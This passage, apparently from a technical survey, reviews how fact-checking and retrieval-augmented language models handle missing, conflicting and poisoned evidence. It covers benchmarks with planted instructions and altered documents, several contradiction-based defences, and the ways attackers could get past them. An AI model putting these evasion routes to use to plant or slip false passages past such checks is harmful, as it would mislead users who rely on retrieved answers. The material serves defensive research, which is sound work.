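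| Model | Wrongly decisive, not enough evidence (35 claims) | Wrongly decisive, conflicting evidence (150 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.0% | 21.3% |

The first group has only 35 claims, so the differences between models on it are uncertain. Xu also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum where possible, which may have lowered the scores. On a second set, built from Wikipedia edits, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly gave a definite verdict on 38% of the claims without enough evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 42%.

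Some errors on conflicting evidence occur even when the model can recognize the conflict. Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and its answer was yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side. More searching can in principle supply missing evidence, as Xu points out, but it can't fix these errors because the model already had evidence for both sides.

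Pavlíček and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, checks claims when it must find the evidence itself. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVER 2.0, a later set with deliberately difficult claims. The system first searched a store of about 50 relevant passages, then all 20.8 million passages of FEVER's Wikipedia snapshot.

| Claims | Correct, tiny store | Correct, full Wikipedia |
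|---|---|---|
| FEVER, evidence exists (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, evidence exists (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |

Almost all of the loss is on claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information". The tiny stores contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these 65 claims, and the system got 38 of those right. For the other 26, the stores had sentences about a related claim, and the system got only 11 right. The full Wikipedia nearly always has something related, and the model tends to classify it as support or refutation.

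Some of those decisive answers could be correct, since Wikipedia may contain evidence that FEVER's annotators missed. Expert annotators with no time limit found many extra sentences of evidence. But when Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, only 4 had the wrong label, so missed evidence probably explains only a small part of the drop.

The opposite error is also common. With the tiny stores, including separate ones for 100 AVeriTeC claims, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases the model had received all the reference evidence, so an operator who sees this verdict can't assume that the store lacks the answer. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and automatic checks on its output overturned a "supported" or "refuted" verdict on the other 18. In one case the model reasoned that the claim was refuted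 but put "supported" in the verdict field, and the checks changed the verdict to "not enough information" because the two didn't match.

### Checking triples in a knowledge graph

To check a claim against a knowledge graph, a system writes the claim as a triple, such as (Lena Hart, designed, Arden Bridge). If the triple is in the graph, the system can look it up. If it isn't, path methods look for an indirect connection between the subject and the object.

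A method that Ciampaglia and colleagues proposed in 2015 prefers short paths through specific things. Let k(v) be the number of links that an intermediate node v has. A path then scores

W = 1 / (1 + Σ ln k(v))

with the sum taken over all the nodes between its two ends, and the triple gets the score of its best path. Suppose passage B arrives, and the graph links both Tom Reyes and the Arden Bridge to a small design firm with three links. The path through the firm scores 1 / (1 + ln 3), or about 0.48. A path through the general node "engineering", with 10,000 links, would score only 0.10.

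This score measures how closely two things are related. The method ignores which relation the claim states, so the path through the firm would equally support "Tom Reyes demolished the Arden Bridge". Later methods learn which kinds of path predict which relation. For example, a path from a person to their birthplace and then to its country is decent evidence of nationality.

If the graph has no entry for Reyes, there is no path and the score is 0. A system that accepts triples above some threshold and rejects the rest will then label B false, although the only evidence is that Reyes is missing from the graph. This violates the open-world assumption. The mistake is easy to make because a method that returns one number has no separate value for "unknown". Training can reinforce it if developers use triples missing from the graph as examples of false statements.

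According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a naive language-model judge treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it, which inflates the count of false claims. The remedy was an explicit rule, with worked examples, that a claim is "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it.

An ontology offers a different kind of check. It is a set of rules about the kinds of things in a graph and the relations between them, such as "a bridge has one opening year" or "no person is a place". A program called a reasoner adds the new triple to the stored facts and tests whether facts and rules can all be true together. Call the rules T, the stored facts A and the new triple t. There are three possible results:

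- T and A entail t, so the triple is supported.
- T, A and t are inconsistent, so the triple is refuted, provided that the rules and stored facts are right.
- Neither holds, so there is not enough information.

The reasoner refutes passage A but can't confirm or refute B or D. Unlike a low path score, that result doesn't suggest that B and D are false, but it also doesn't indicate whether B is plausible, which a path might.

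Constraint checks need careful preparation. In OWL, the standard language for web ontologies, two names may refer to the same thing unless a statement rules this out. If a relation allows only one value and the graph gives both Salzburg and Vienna, an OWL reasoner infers that they are two names for one city. It reports an inconsistency only if someone has declared them different.

Kekatos and colleagues argue that consistency methods suit fact-checking because professional fact-checkers work in much the same way, by reconciling a claim with accepted sources. This defence depends on the sources being reliable, and someone may have tampered with them.

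### Contaminated evidence

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduces RAGuard, a set of 2,648 political claims with evidence from Reddit discussions that may be supporting, misleading or unrelated. All five models tested, which are now old, classified the claims less accurately with retrieved text than without it. Documents in RAGuard are labelled "misleading" based on their effect on language models, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from how the documents were selected. The only allowed answers are "true" and "false", so a model cannot answer that the evidence is inadequate.

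The benchmark *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes "uncertain" among its six labels. For each of its 638 claims, the experimenters selected three of the collected evidence documents and replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. They compared four methods. Direct asks a model for one judgement, RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim, SAFE checks individual facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table gives the share of claims that each method labelled exactly correctly with GPT-5.4.

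| Method | Clean evidence | One document with altered facts | All three with altered facts | All three with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2% | 38.7% | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% | 42.8% |

Real documents with a few altered facts did the most damage on average, more than passages a model wrote from scratch. STEEL defended well against planted instructions but not against altered facts. Elaborate methods often did worse than a single judgement. One altered document out of three cut RAFTS's accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%, perhaps because the method builds a full argument from whatever it receives. Many of its errors were near misses, such as "half true" for "mostly true", so its score fell only from 82.5 to 61.4 on a scale that gives partial credit for nearby labels.

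RAFTS kept 31.5% accuracy in the same test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it doesn't collapse with every model. No method was best against every kind of poisoning on either model.

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated the evidence earlier, during training. Their verifier, DeBERTa, has to learn the task from labelled claims and retrieved evidence. They added five false sentences to the evidence for each training claim and left the evidence for the test claims clean. The experiment therefore measures how much contaminated training evidence harms a verifier, and doesn't show how a trained verifier would react to a false passage when checking a claim.

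On LIAR-RAW, a benchmark with six truth labels, the false sentences made up 7.4% of the training evidence but up to 35% of what was retrieved. The verifier's F1, a summary of precision and recall, fell by about half. On RAWFC, which has three labels and where false sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence, F1 fell much less. The table gives averages over five runs, with a range where two retrievers differed.

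| Training evidence | F1 on LIAR-RAW | F1 on RAWFC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.27 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Contaminated, no defence | 0.13–0.14 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Contaminated, RAGDefender | 0.14–0.15 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Contaminated, TrustRAG | 0.20–0.23 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Contaminated, GLAD | 0.24 | 0.56–0.57 |

GLAD, the researchers' own defence, retrieves 20 sentences and discards the 10 least similar to the others in meaning and wording. It removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences. Discarding half at random would remove about 50% of them, so the recovery in F1 is the more convincing result. On clean evidence, GLAD barely changed accuracy.

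GLAD relies on true sentences outnumbering false ones. It does not judge whether a sentence is true, so an accurate report that no other source has picked up may look as isolated as a fabrication. Qazi and colleagues also did not test GLAD against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### What to do with passages B and D

Under FEVER's rules, both B and D get "not enough information". Judging by the results of Pavlíček and colleagues, a model is more likely to get D right, because B comes with a related sentence that the model may mistake for a refutation.

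The verdict doesn't tell the system what to do next. It can treat the passage as false and discard it, treat it as true and use it, or search further. Let f be the share of such passages that are false, L the cost of accepting a false one and M the cost of discarding a true one. The expected costs per passage are then

discard: (1 − f) · M

accept: f · L

In the example with 1,000 passages, f was 9.5%. Discarding does less harm on average only if accepting a false passage is at least 9.5 times as bad as losing a true one. For B, which concerns a credit in an archive, the two errors may be about equally bad, so accepting would do less harm. For D, discarding a true report of cracks could be far worse than sending an engineer to a sound bridge.

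That calculation assumes that f is constant. An attacker who knows that the system accepts unresolved passages will write more of them, and once half of them are false, accepting them is better only if L is smaller than M. Discarding them all defeats this attack but also keeps new information out of the store.

Searching further is worthwhile if it resolves enough cases to pay for itself. If a search costs s and correctly settles a share r of the passages, leaving the rest as they were, the condition is

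s < r · min(f · L, (1 − f) · M)

If L is 20 times M, the average loss per passage is 0.905M for discarding and 1.9M for accepting. A search that settles 40% of cases can therefore reduce the average loss by up to 0.36M per passage.

The share r may be low in practice. Pavlíček and colleagues let an agent choose its own searches over the full collections. It made about 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single-search system. The agent's accuracy was 66% against the single-search system's 62% on FEVER, 52% against 57% on FEVER 2.0 and 42% against 36% on AVeriTeC. Two runs of the single-search system differed from each other by about as much, and the agent showed no clear gain on 714 further claims. A stronger model might make better use of the extra searches. But the formula also assumes that searching never makes matters worse. If the attacker has planted several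 copies of B, further searching may only find the copies.

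## Defences that search retrieved passages for contradictions

Several defences against poisoned passages compare the retrieved passages with one another and discard whatever disagrees with the majority. Some also compare the passages with the model's parametric knowledge. A system can make these comparisons even if it has no time for further searches and no more trusted store to consult.

### The largest set of passages that agree

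Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a fairly simple version for search engines with AI-written answers. It has four steps:

1. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone. The system drops a passage if the model replies "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it gives contradiction a probability of at least 50%, the system links the two passages.
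3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no links between them.
4. The language model answers the question again, using only the passages in that set.

Mathematicians call the set in step 3 a maximum independent set. No fast general method for finding one is known, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, and a computer can try them all in milliseconds. The system uses rank only to break ties between equally large sets. It prefers the set with the higher-ranked passages, on the theory that search engine developers have spent decades making it hard to push a bad page to the top. For example, if passages {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie, it keeps {1, 2, 3}.

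### Three old tolls and one new one

The first step changes what the NLI model compares. Suppose a driver asks what the toll is on the Arden Bridge, and the retriever returns four passages. Three give the 2019 toll of 2 dollars, and the fourth, passage C, gives the toll of 5 dollars that has applied since March 2026.

These passages only compete, because each toll can be right for its own date. But Shen and colleagues prompt the model to answer "with only keywords", so it will probably answer "2 dollars" for passages 1 to 3 and "5 dollars" for passage 4. Without the dates, these look like contradictory answers to the same question. The system then links passage 4 to each of the other three, keeps {1, 2, 3} and tells the driver that the toll is 2 dollars.

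The procedure does this whether C is an honest update or a planted passage. Ranking C first wouldn't help, because a set of three passages beats a set of one. If the toll really has gone up, the new figure starts to win only when four retrieved passages report it, or when three do and one of them ranks above all the old ones. A model might avoid the problem by answering "I don't know" when given a page about 2019, but that depends on the model and on how the driver phrases the question.

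Passage B probably fares the same way. "Lena Hart" and "Tom Reyes" are compatible as two of a bridge's designers, but they appear to conflict as complete answers to "Who designed the Arden Bridge?" But if someone asks what the 2021 inspection found, only passage D has an answer, so the system drops the other passages and accepts D. Asking the question first therefore makes the defence stricter about competing passages than comparing whole passages would, but no stricter about unopposed ones.

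Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a consistent majority among the retrieved passages, and that it can keep one valid answer and discard the others when a question has several. They suggest that a future version could look for several large sets of consistent passages and present each, or ask the user what they meant.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shen and colleagues also prove that their method works under certain conditions. Let k be the number of passages that yield an answer, k′ the number of planted ones among them, and m = k − k′ the number of honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the NLI model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

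k′ ≤ k/5

ε₁ < μ/m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ) · e · m)

where e is about 2.718, μ is a small constant below 1/2 and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If k is large enough, the set that the system keeps then contains no planted passage with probability at least 1 − e^(−O(k)), which means that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The idea of the proof is that honest passages rarely contradict one another, so at least (1 − μ)m of them form a set without links. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the planted ones can't form a set that large by themselves. A planted passage can get into such a set only alongside many honest ones, and only if the NLI model misses its contradiction with every one of them.

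With 20 passages, 4 of them planted, and μ set to 1/4, the theorem requires the NLI model to report false contradictions between honest answers less than 1.6% of the time and to miss real ones less than about 25% of the time. The first limit is μ/m, so it gets stricter as the number of passages grows. The theorem's guarantee is also very weak at this size, because the proof shows only that one of the method's two kinds of failure has a probability of at most 54%.

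The true chance of failure is probably much lower than that. Shen and colleagues estimated it by simulating 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones. Planted passages almost never got into the largest set until there were about 3 of them among 10 passages, or 7 among 20. A second theorem shows that, with a perfect NLI model, the largest set consists of exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half of the passages are planted.

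The weakest assumption is that the NLI model's errors are independent. Suppose eight honest passages all give the same answer, and the model misses a contradiction 20% of the time. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing all eight contradictions would be 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million. But the eight answers are nearly identical, so a model that misses the first contradiction will probably miss the other seven, and the real chance could be close to 20%.

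Honest disagreement causes a similar problem for ε₁. The theorem counts any reported contradiction between two honest passages as an NLI error. In the toll example, if C is honest, three of the six pairs count as errors, a rate of 50% against a limit of a few percent. The theorem guarantees only that planted passages are kept out, so a true minority may be removed as well.

### How ReliabilityRAG performed

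Shen and colleagues tested the method with three small models. The table gives accuracy on 100 news questions from the RealtimeQA benchmark. Each question came with ten passages, and a planted false text replaced either the first or the last.

| Model | Clean: standard / defended | First replaced: standard / defended | Last replaced: standard / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64% / 70% | 43% / 70% | 17% / 70% |
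| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% / 70% | 51% / 67% | 42% / 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% / 76% | 45% / 70% | 55% / 76% |

These are good results, and the defence added little time, raising the median time per question with Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. But on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with the defence (60.4%) than with AstuteRAG (66.4%), which relies more on the model's memory, when the planted text came first.

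One planted passage in ten is well under the theorem's limit of one fifth, but that limit applies only to passages that answer the question. On average, 26% of the RealtimeQA passages contained the true answer word for word. If the system drops most of the others, the graph may contain only two or three genuine passages alongside the planted one, which would then make up a quarter or more of the graph.

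Another of their experiments indicates how much the contradiction test contributes. They planted hidden instructions instead of false statements, and reversed each NLI verdict with a probability of 50%, which made the verdicts random. With Mistral-7B and the planted text in last place, accuracy was 12% without a defence, 51% with random verdicts and 60% with the NLI model's actual verdicts. Most of that gain must therefore come from other parts of the method, perhaps from keeping only a few passages and preferring highly ranked ones. With the planted text in first place, the three figures were 49%, 55% and 68%, so the contradiction test accounted for most of the gain in that case.

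For longer lists, Shen and colleagues use a sampling version. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, favouring higher-ranked ones, generates an answer from each pair, and applies the same graph to the 20 answers. Planted instructions reached the final set for 0.8% of questions when placed last in the list and 61.4% when placed first. The latter figure rose to 72.4% when the planted answer no longer contradicted the true one outright. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model also followed the weaker wording less often.

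### Keeping the previous answer in the graph

A search engine that receives the same question every week can also compare this week's passages with last week's answer. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to separate attacks from real changes. As in ReliabilityRAG, a model answers from each passage and an NLI model compares the answers. The system then divides the passages into "keep" and "discard" so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty is higher for discarding a passage that ranks highly and agrees with many others, and for keeping one that contradicts well-supported passages. Separating two passages that agree also adds a penalty.

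The previous answer joins the graph as an extra node. Let π be the earlier belief that this answer was right, and L the average degree to which the new passages entail it. The updated belief is

π · L / (π · L + (1 − π)(1 − L))

Suppose the prior belief π that a toll is 2 dollars is 0.8. If three of four new passages fully support that figure and the fourth doesn't support it at all, L is 0.75 and the belief rises to 0.92. If only one of the four supports it, L is 0.25 and the belief falls to 0.57. A single odd passage therefore doesn't displace the old answer, but belief in it weakens as more sources stop supporting it.

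Chen and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences on a data set of changing search results. But the formula responds to how many passages have changed, not why. The first accurate report of a new toll would still be outweighed by the older ones, and an attacker who planted passages for long enough could make a false toll look like a real increase.

### MIRAGE's graph of claims

A good answer to a question like "Who was Alan Turing?" contains dozens of facts, so comparing short answers doesn't suit it. *MIRAGE*, the defence for long answers mentioned earlier, compares sentences instead. It retrieves 20 passages, treats each sentence as a claim and keeps up to 120 claims. To save time, it compares two claims only if they come from different passages and at least 62% of the distinct words in the shorter claim also appear in the other.

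For each remaining pair, an NLI model gives probabilities of entailment and contradiction, which become two weights:

support = max(0, 2 · P(entailment) − 1)

contradiction = P(contradiction)

The link counts as support or contradiction, whichever has the larger weight, and MIRAGE ignores neutral pairs. It also searches for evidence against the eight highest-ranked claims by adding words such as "myth" and "correction" to the query. It penalises a claim if any of the passages found this way contradicts it.

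MIRAGE then gives each claim c a score:

s(c) = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 · trust + 0.3 · r

Here n is the number of claims that support c, and r is the retrieval score of c's passage, on a scale up to 1. Trust depends on the kind of website, from 0.9 for Wikipedia down to 0.2 for a forum. The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to a claim's score, while going from the least to the most trusted kind of site adds only 0.35, so agreement counts for more than reputation. Finally, the system removes claims one at a time as long as each removal increases the sum of the remaining claims' scores and support weights, minus their contradiction weights.

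In the Arden Bridge example, "Lena Hart designed the Arden Bridge" and "Tom Reyes designed the Arden Bridge" share four of six words, or 0.67, so MIRAGE compares them. Suppose the first claim is on Wikipedia and has one supporting claim, the second is on a commercial site and has none, and r is 1 for both. Their scores are then 1.44 and 0.55. If the NLI model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9, removing the Reyes claim loses 0.55 and gains 0.9, so MIRAGE removes it. If the NLI model correctly labels the pair neutral, removing the claim gains nothing, so MIRAGE keeps it.

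The sentence "A 2021 inspection found cracks in the Arden Bridge" shares only three words with the claim about Hart, an overlap of 0.5, so MIRAGE never compares the two. Every claim's score is above zero, so removing a claim with no contradictions always lowers the total. Pruning therefore can't remove an unopposed claim, true or false, unless the search for counter-evidence finds a contradiction.

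### The gate

After pruning, MIRAGE uses the retrieved text only if contradictions make up no more than 98% of the remaining links and the remaining claims come from at least two web domains. Otherwise, the model ignores the passages and answers from its parametric knowledge, with instructions to be open about uncertainty.

The first condition is extremely lenient, since retrieved text with 49 contradictions and one supporting link would satisfy it. Even so, the gate seems to separate good retrieval from bad. It accepted the retrieved text for 87.2% of questions when all the passages were clean (a false-alarm rate of 12.8%), 48.6% when half were false and none when all were false.

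The false passages came from GPT-4o-mini, which rewrote real ones in four ways, in roughly equal numbers:

| Kind of corruption | What changes |
|---|---|
| Unambiguous | One checkable fact, such as a year or a place |
| Conflicting | A key claim, so that the passage contradicts the original |
| Misleading | The framing or selection of facts |
| Fabricated | Invented details, such as a committee or a study that doesn't exist |

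The last two kinds could in principle include fabrications without contradictions, so separate results for them would be very useful, but the paper gives only totals for all four kinds together. The corruption rules required every rewritten passage to change at least one concrete fact. In the example of a fabricated passage, the America's Cup is a race between three yachts instead of two, and the trophy has a different nickname. The example of a misleading passage changes a date of death and the length of a prison sentence. Both examples contradict the original passages. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether MIRAGE can handle contradictions.

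### Results and ablations

The scores below combine the precision and recall of the facts in each answer, averaged over four sets of questions. "Standard" means ordinary RAG.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean: standard / MIRAGE | Half false: standard / MIRAGE | All false: standard / MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 / 87.6 | 53.9 / 83.4 | 39.9 / 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 / 83.6 | 54.4 / 80.5 | 37.7 / 73.7 |
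| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 / 78.5 | 46.6 / 75.0 | 30.9 / 71.4 |

When every passage is false, the gate blocks them all, so the last column measures how well the model answers from memory. MIRAGE's small advantage over "no retrieval" in that column must come from its more cautious instructions. Relying on memory lowers scores more on subjects the model knows less well. On biographies, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5 with standard RAG and clean passages, but 61.9 with MIRAGE when all the passages were false.

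*MIRAGE* compares its method with ten earlier ones, using GPT-4o-mini. On all four sets, none of the ten did better than the model ignoring the passages and answering from memory, even when only half the passages were false.

The next table shows what happened to GPT-4o-mini's average score when the researchers removed parts of the defence.

| Version | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|
| Full MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |
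| No search for counter-evidence | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| No contradiction condition | 70.1 | 74.2 |
| No source-diversity condition | 71.3 | 57.3 |
| No gate conditions | 69.6 | 47.7 |

When all the passages were false, removing MIRAGE's requirement for two web domains did much more damage than removing its limit on contradictions. This is odd, because MIRAGE is based on the idea that false passages contradict one another, and false text can come from many domains. The way the researchers made the false passages may explain the result. Their rewriting rules banned web addresses, and MIRAGE assigns a passage without an address to a domain called "unknown". If the rewritten passages lost their addresses, they would all appear to come from one domain, and the gate would block them for that reason alone.

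It is also unclear whether the rewritten passages contradicted one another, because GPT-4o-mini altered each one separately. Two passages about the United Nations would conflict if they gave different false dates for its charter, but might not if one changed the date and the other the city, depending on what else they mention. The paper doesn't count the contradictions, but it reports that, for a sample of 30 questions, MIRAGE compared an average of 128 pairs of claims when the passages were clean and 55 when all were false. The drop, presumably because rewriting reduced the number of shared words, gave MIRAGE fewer chances to find a contradiction.

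Pruning also removed relatively few claims in that sample, keeping an average of 40.6 out of 50 when half the passages were false. Some of the kept claims must have come from the false passages, but many sentences in a false passage are still true, so this doesn't prove that pruning kept many falsehoods.

*ArbGraph* (2026) describes a similar graph of supporting and contradicting claims for long answers. It repeatedly adjusts each claim's credibility according to the claims linked to it, rather than pruning once, and suppresses weak claims before the model starts writing. The paper reports better recall of facts and fewer hallucinations on two benchmarks. Like MIRAGE, it can link claims only where one bears on another.

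### Checking passages against a model's memory

If planted passages are in the majority, comparing passages with one another favours the attacker. A language model's memory offers a second opinion that the attacker can't edit by adding text to the collection. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, use it as the last of three filters:

- The first filter groups the 50 retrieved passages by similarity, using a different encoder from the retriever's, and keeps the largest group.
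- The second drops passages whose opening words closely match the question, which is a surface feature of one well-known attack.
- The third asks a language model to answer the question from memory, then to judge whether each passage agrees with that answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter uncertain. It drops a passage only for a strong contradiction with no sign of a legitimate update.

The third filter is slow, so by default TRIS uses it only when the first two disagree. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model, TRIS cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take two steps to answer. Nearly all of the reduction on Natural Questions came from the second filter, which uses a surface feature. That filter alone brought the rate down to 4%, while the memory check alone left it at 68%.

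The memory check helps when the planted passages lack that surface feature. On Natural Questions, such attacks succeeded 32% of the time with only the first two filters. Adding the memory check cut this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. However, running the memory check on every passage raised the original attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 12% to 31%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the model discarding true passages that didn't match its memory.

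This kind of check is limited by what the verifier knows. The memory check reached no verdict on any of ten questions about events after the model's training. TRIS keeps a passage when there is no verdict, so it wrongly dropped none of the 50 clean passages. The first two filters still removed all 30 planted ones. This design is sensible, but the memory check gives no protection on new or private subjects. A model with no knowledge of the Arden Bridge would let all four passages through. A model that had learned the 2-dollar toll might still let C through, because C's date suggests a legitimate update.

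Plausible falsehoods can get past filters even on familiar subjects. In one HotpotQA case, a planted passage imitated the style of the real Wikipedia article and changed only the name that answered the question. It passed all three filters, partly because the false name was plausible. According to Bin Munir and colleagues, passages like this account for most of the attacks that still succeeded on HotpotQA.

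*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines memory with a comparison of the passages. Its first stage removes a document only if two tests both flag it. One test looks for tight clusters of similar documents. In the other, a language model extracts a document's entities, purpose and relations and compares their structure with that of ten human-verified documents. Those ten come from the whole data set, not from pages about the question, so they show what a normal document looks like but don't provide facts to check against.

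In the second stage, a language model judges whether each retrieved passage fits the question, the other passages and the model's own knowledge. Removing this stage weakened the defence more than removing the first. With Mistral-12B on HotpotQA at the highest level of poisoning, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the full system, 25% without the first stage and 56% without the second.

### Models that reconcile the conflict themselves

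The remaining methods ask a language model to work out an answer from the conflicting information. *Astute RAG* (2024) describes AstuteRAG, in which the model first writes down what it knows about the question. The model then combines this text with the retrieved passages, tracking whether each statement came from memory or retrieval, and chooses the most reliable answer.

Si and colleagues compared AstuteRAG with their own system on five models. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions at the highest level of poisoning.

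| Model | No defence | AstuteRAG | SeCon-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 93.6% | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-12B | 90.9% | 38.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2% | 31.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 10.9% | 0.0% |

AstuteRAG works much better with the larger models, which fits the earlier finding that it protected GPT-5.2 far better than GPT-5-mini. SeCon-RAG does well with all five models, but its accuracy figures suggest that the test was favourable to it. DeepSeek-R1 answered 96.4% of these heavily poisoned questions correctly with SeCon-RAG, compared with 80.0% with standard RAG and clean passages. The poisoned passages can hardly have supplied the right answers, so the model must have been able to answer most of the questions without retrieval.

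*FaithfulRAG* (2025) has nearly the opposite aim, which is to keep the answer faithful to the retrieved text. It identifies individual facts on which the text and the model's memory disagree. With Mistral-7B, it scored 81.7% on the FaithEval benchmark, 8.5 points above the next best method. Following the text is useful when the model's memory is out of date, but harmful when the passage is poisoned.

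AstuteRAG and FaithfulRAG look for one answer, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) points out that some questions have several. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one passage may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the professor. A majority vote could easily leave out the professor's birth year, because he tends to appear in fewer passages.

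MADAM-RAG assigns each passage to a separate copy of the language model, which answers from that passage alone. Another copy, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which seem valid. The other copies then read the summary and may defend or revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. In the paper's example, the system keeps both 1963 and 1956 because they belong to different people. It rejects 1998, which comes from a false passage about the basketball player.

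MADAM-RAG beat AstuteRAG by 11.4 percentage points on a set of ambiguous questions with Llama 3.3 70B, and by 13.1 points on FaithEval with Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the benefit seems to come from the aggregator. With the Llama model on FaithEval, the aggregator added 19 points and the extra rounds of discussion added 5.3.

Wang and colleagues also built a harder test, RAMDocs, from 500 questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. The passages for a question may include irrelevant pages and pages in which a plausible wrong name or number replaces the right one. No existing method gave exactly the right set of answers more than 32.6% of the time. MADAM-RAG did better, but it still lost accuracy when some answers had many more supporting passages than others. It also did poorly under *MIRAGE*'s conditions. With half the passages false, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.5 with MADAM-RAG on one set of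 long-answer questions, but 86.9 from memory alone.

MADAM-RAG is the only one of these methods designed to keep multiple compatible answers, which is right for passage B if Tom Reyes did help design the bridge. But the aggregator has to judge compatibility from the passages, and "Lena Hart" and "Tom Reyes" are compatible answers whether or not B is true. If B is false, the system may well name both engineers, and the reader can't tell that one of them had nothing to do with the bridge.

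## Why detectors miss false passages that contradict nothing

A more accurate test of compatibility wouldn't help MADAM-RAG reject passage B if that passage is false. A true passage and a false one can have the same logical relation to everything the system holds, and a detector that uses only that relation can't distinguish them.

### The equal-labels argument

Suppose two towns each have a retrieval system whose store contains nothing about bridge inspections. Each system receives a passage about cracks found in a 2021 inspection, which took place in one town but was invented in the other. Both passages are neutral towards every text in their store, so a detector that uses only the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral gets the same input in both towns and has to treat the passages alike.

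Let g be the probability that the detector flags a passage that is neutral towards everything. For passages of this kind,

recall on fabrications = g = false-alarm rate on true passages

The value of g is 0 for a contradiction detector and 1 for a support checker. For any g above 0, a detector's precision on these passages equals the share of them that are false (9.5% in the earlier example of 1,000 passages).

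The argument applies only to passages with the same pattern of labels. Fabrications as a whole may contradict the store more often than honest passages do, which is why contradiction detection catches any of them. The argument also covers only the labels. A real classifier computes the probabilities behind them from the wording, so those probabilities could contain some information about style.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove something similar about supervisors who judge a model's answers. If checking an answer takes more resources than the supervisor has, a well-founded answer and a plausible invention look the same, so both receive the same reward and training can't teach the model to treat them differently. The proof assumes that the two look identical. In their experiments, however, combinations of text features separated sound answers from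 fabrications somewhat better than chance. The model's uncertainty about each word separated them better, but a retrieval system can't recover that kind of record from a web page that somebody else wrote.

### Information beyond the labels

Anything that differs between the two towns, other than the labels, could in principle help.

| Information | How it could help with passage D | Main weakness |
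|---|---|---|
| Writing style | An invented report may not read like an engineer's | A careful writer can imitate one |
| Prior plausibility | Cracks in an old bridge are likelier than a deck of solid gold | Plausible lies pass and surprising truths fail |
| Source | The bridge authority is a better source than an unknown website | The system needs a record of the source that the writer can't alter |
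| Date | A page dated 2020 can't report a 2021 inspection | The writer may have chosen the date |
| New evidence | The inspection file would settle the matter | It may be costly to find, missing or planted |

Readers can reject some invented news stories as implausible. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) opens with a fluent GPT-4 story about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, which a reader can dismiss without checking any record of that day. Most invented news is more plausible. The paper found that models could not reach a verdict on many individual claims, and it argues that claims about new events need their own method because existing knowledge sources don't cover them.

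Text alone can still help a model judge whether recent news is real. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) had copies of GPT-4o debate whether 596 Chinese news items were real. All the items appeared after the model's training data ended. The method classified 83.9% correctly, while calling every item real would have scored 57%. However, the items came from a website that debunks rumours, and circulating rumours are probably easier to recognise than a sober report written to deceive.

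Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a harder test on systems that forecast share prices and events from retrieved news, all of it too recent for the models to know about. They took 195 sets of five passages, each set containing one invented article, and asked four models whether each passage was fabricated, showing them one passage at a time.

| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
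|---|---|---|
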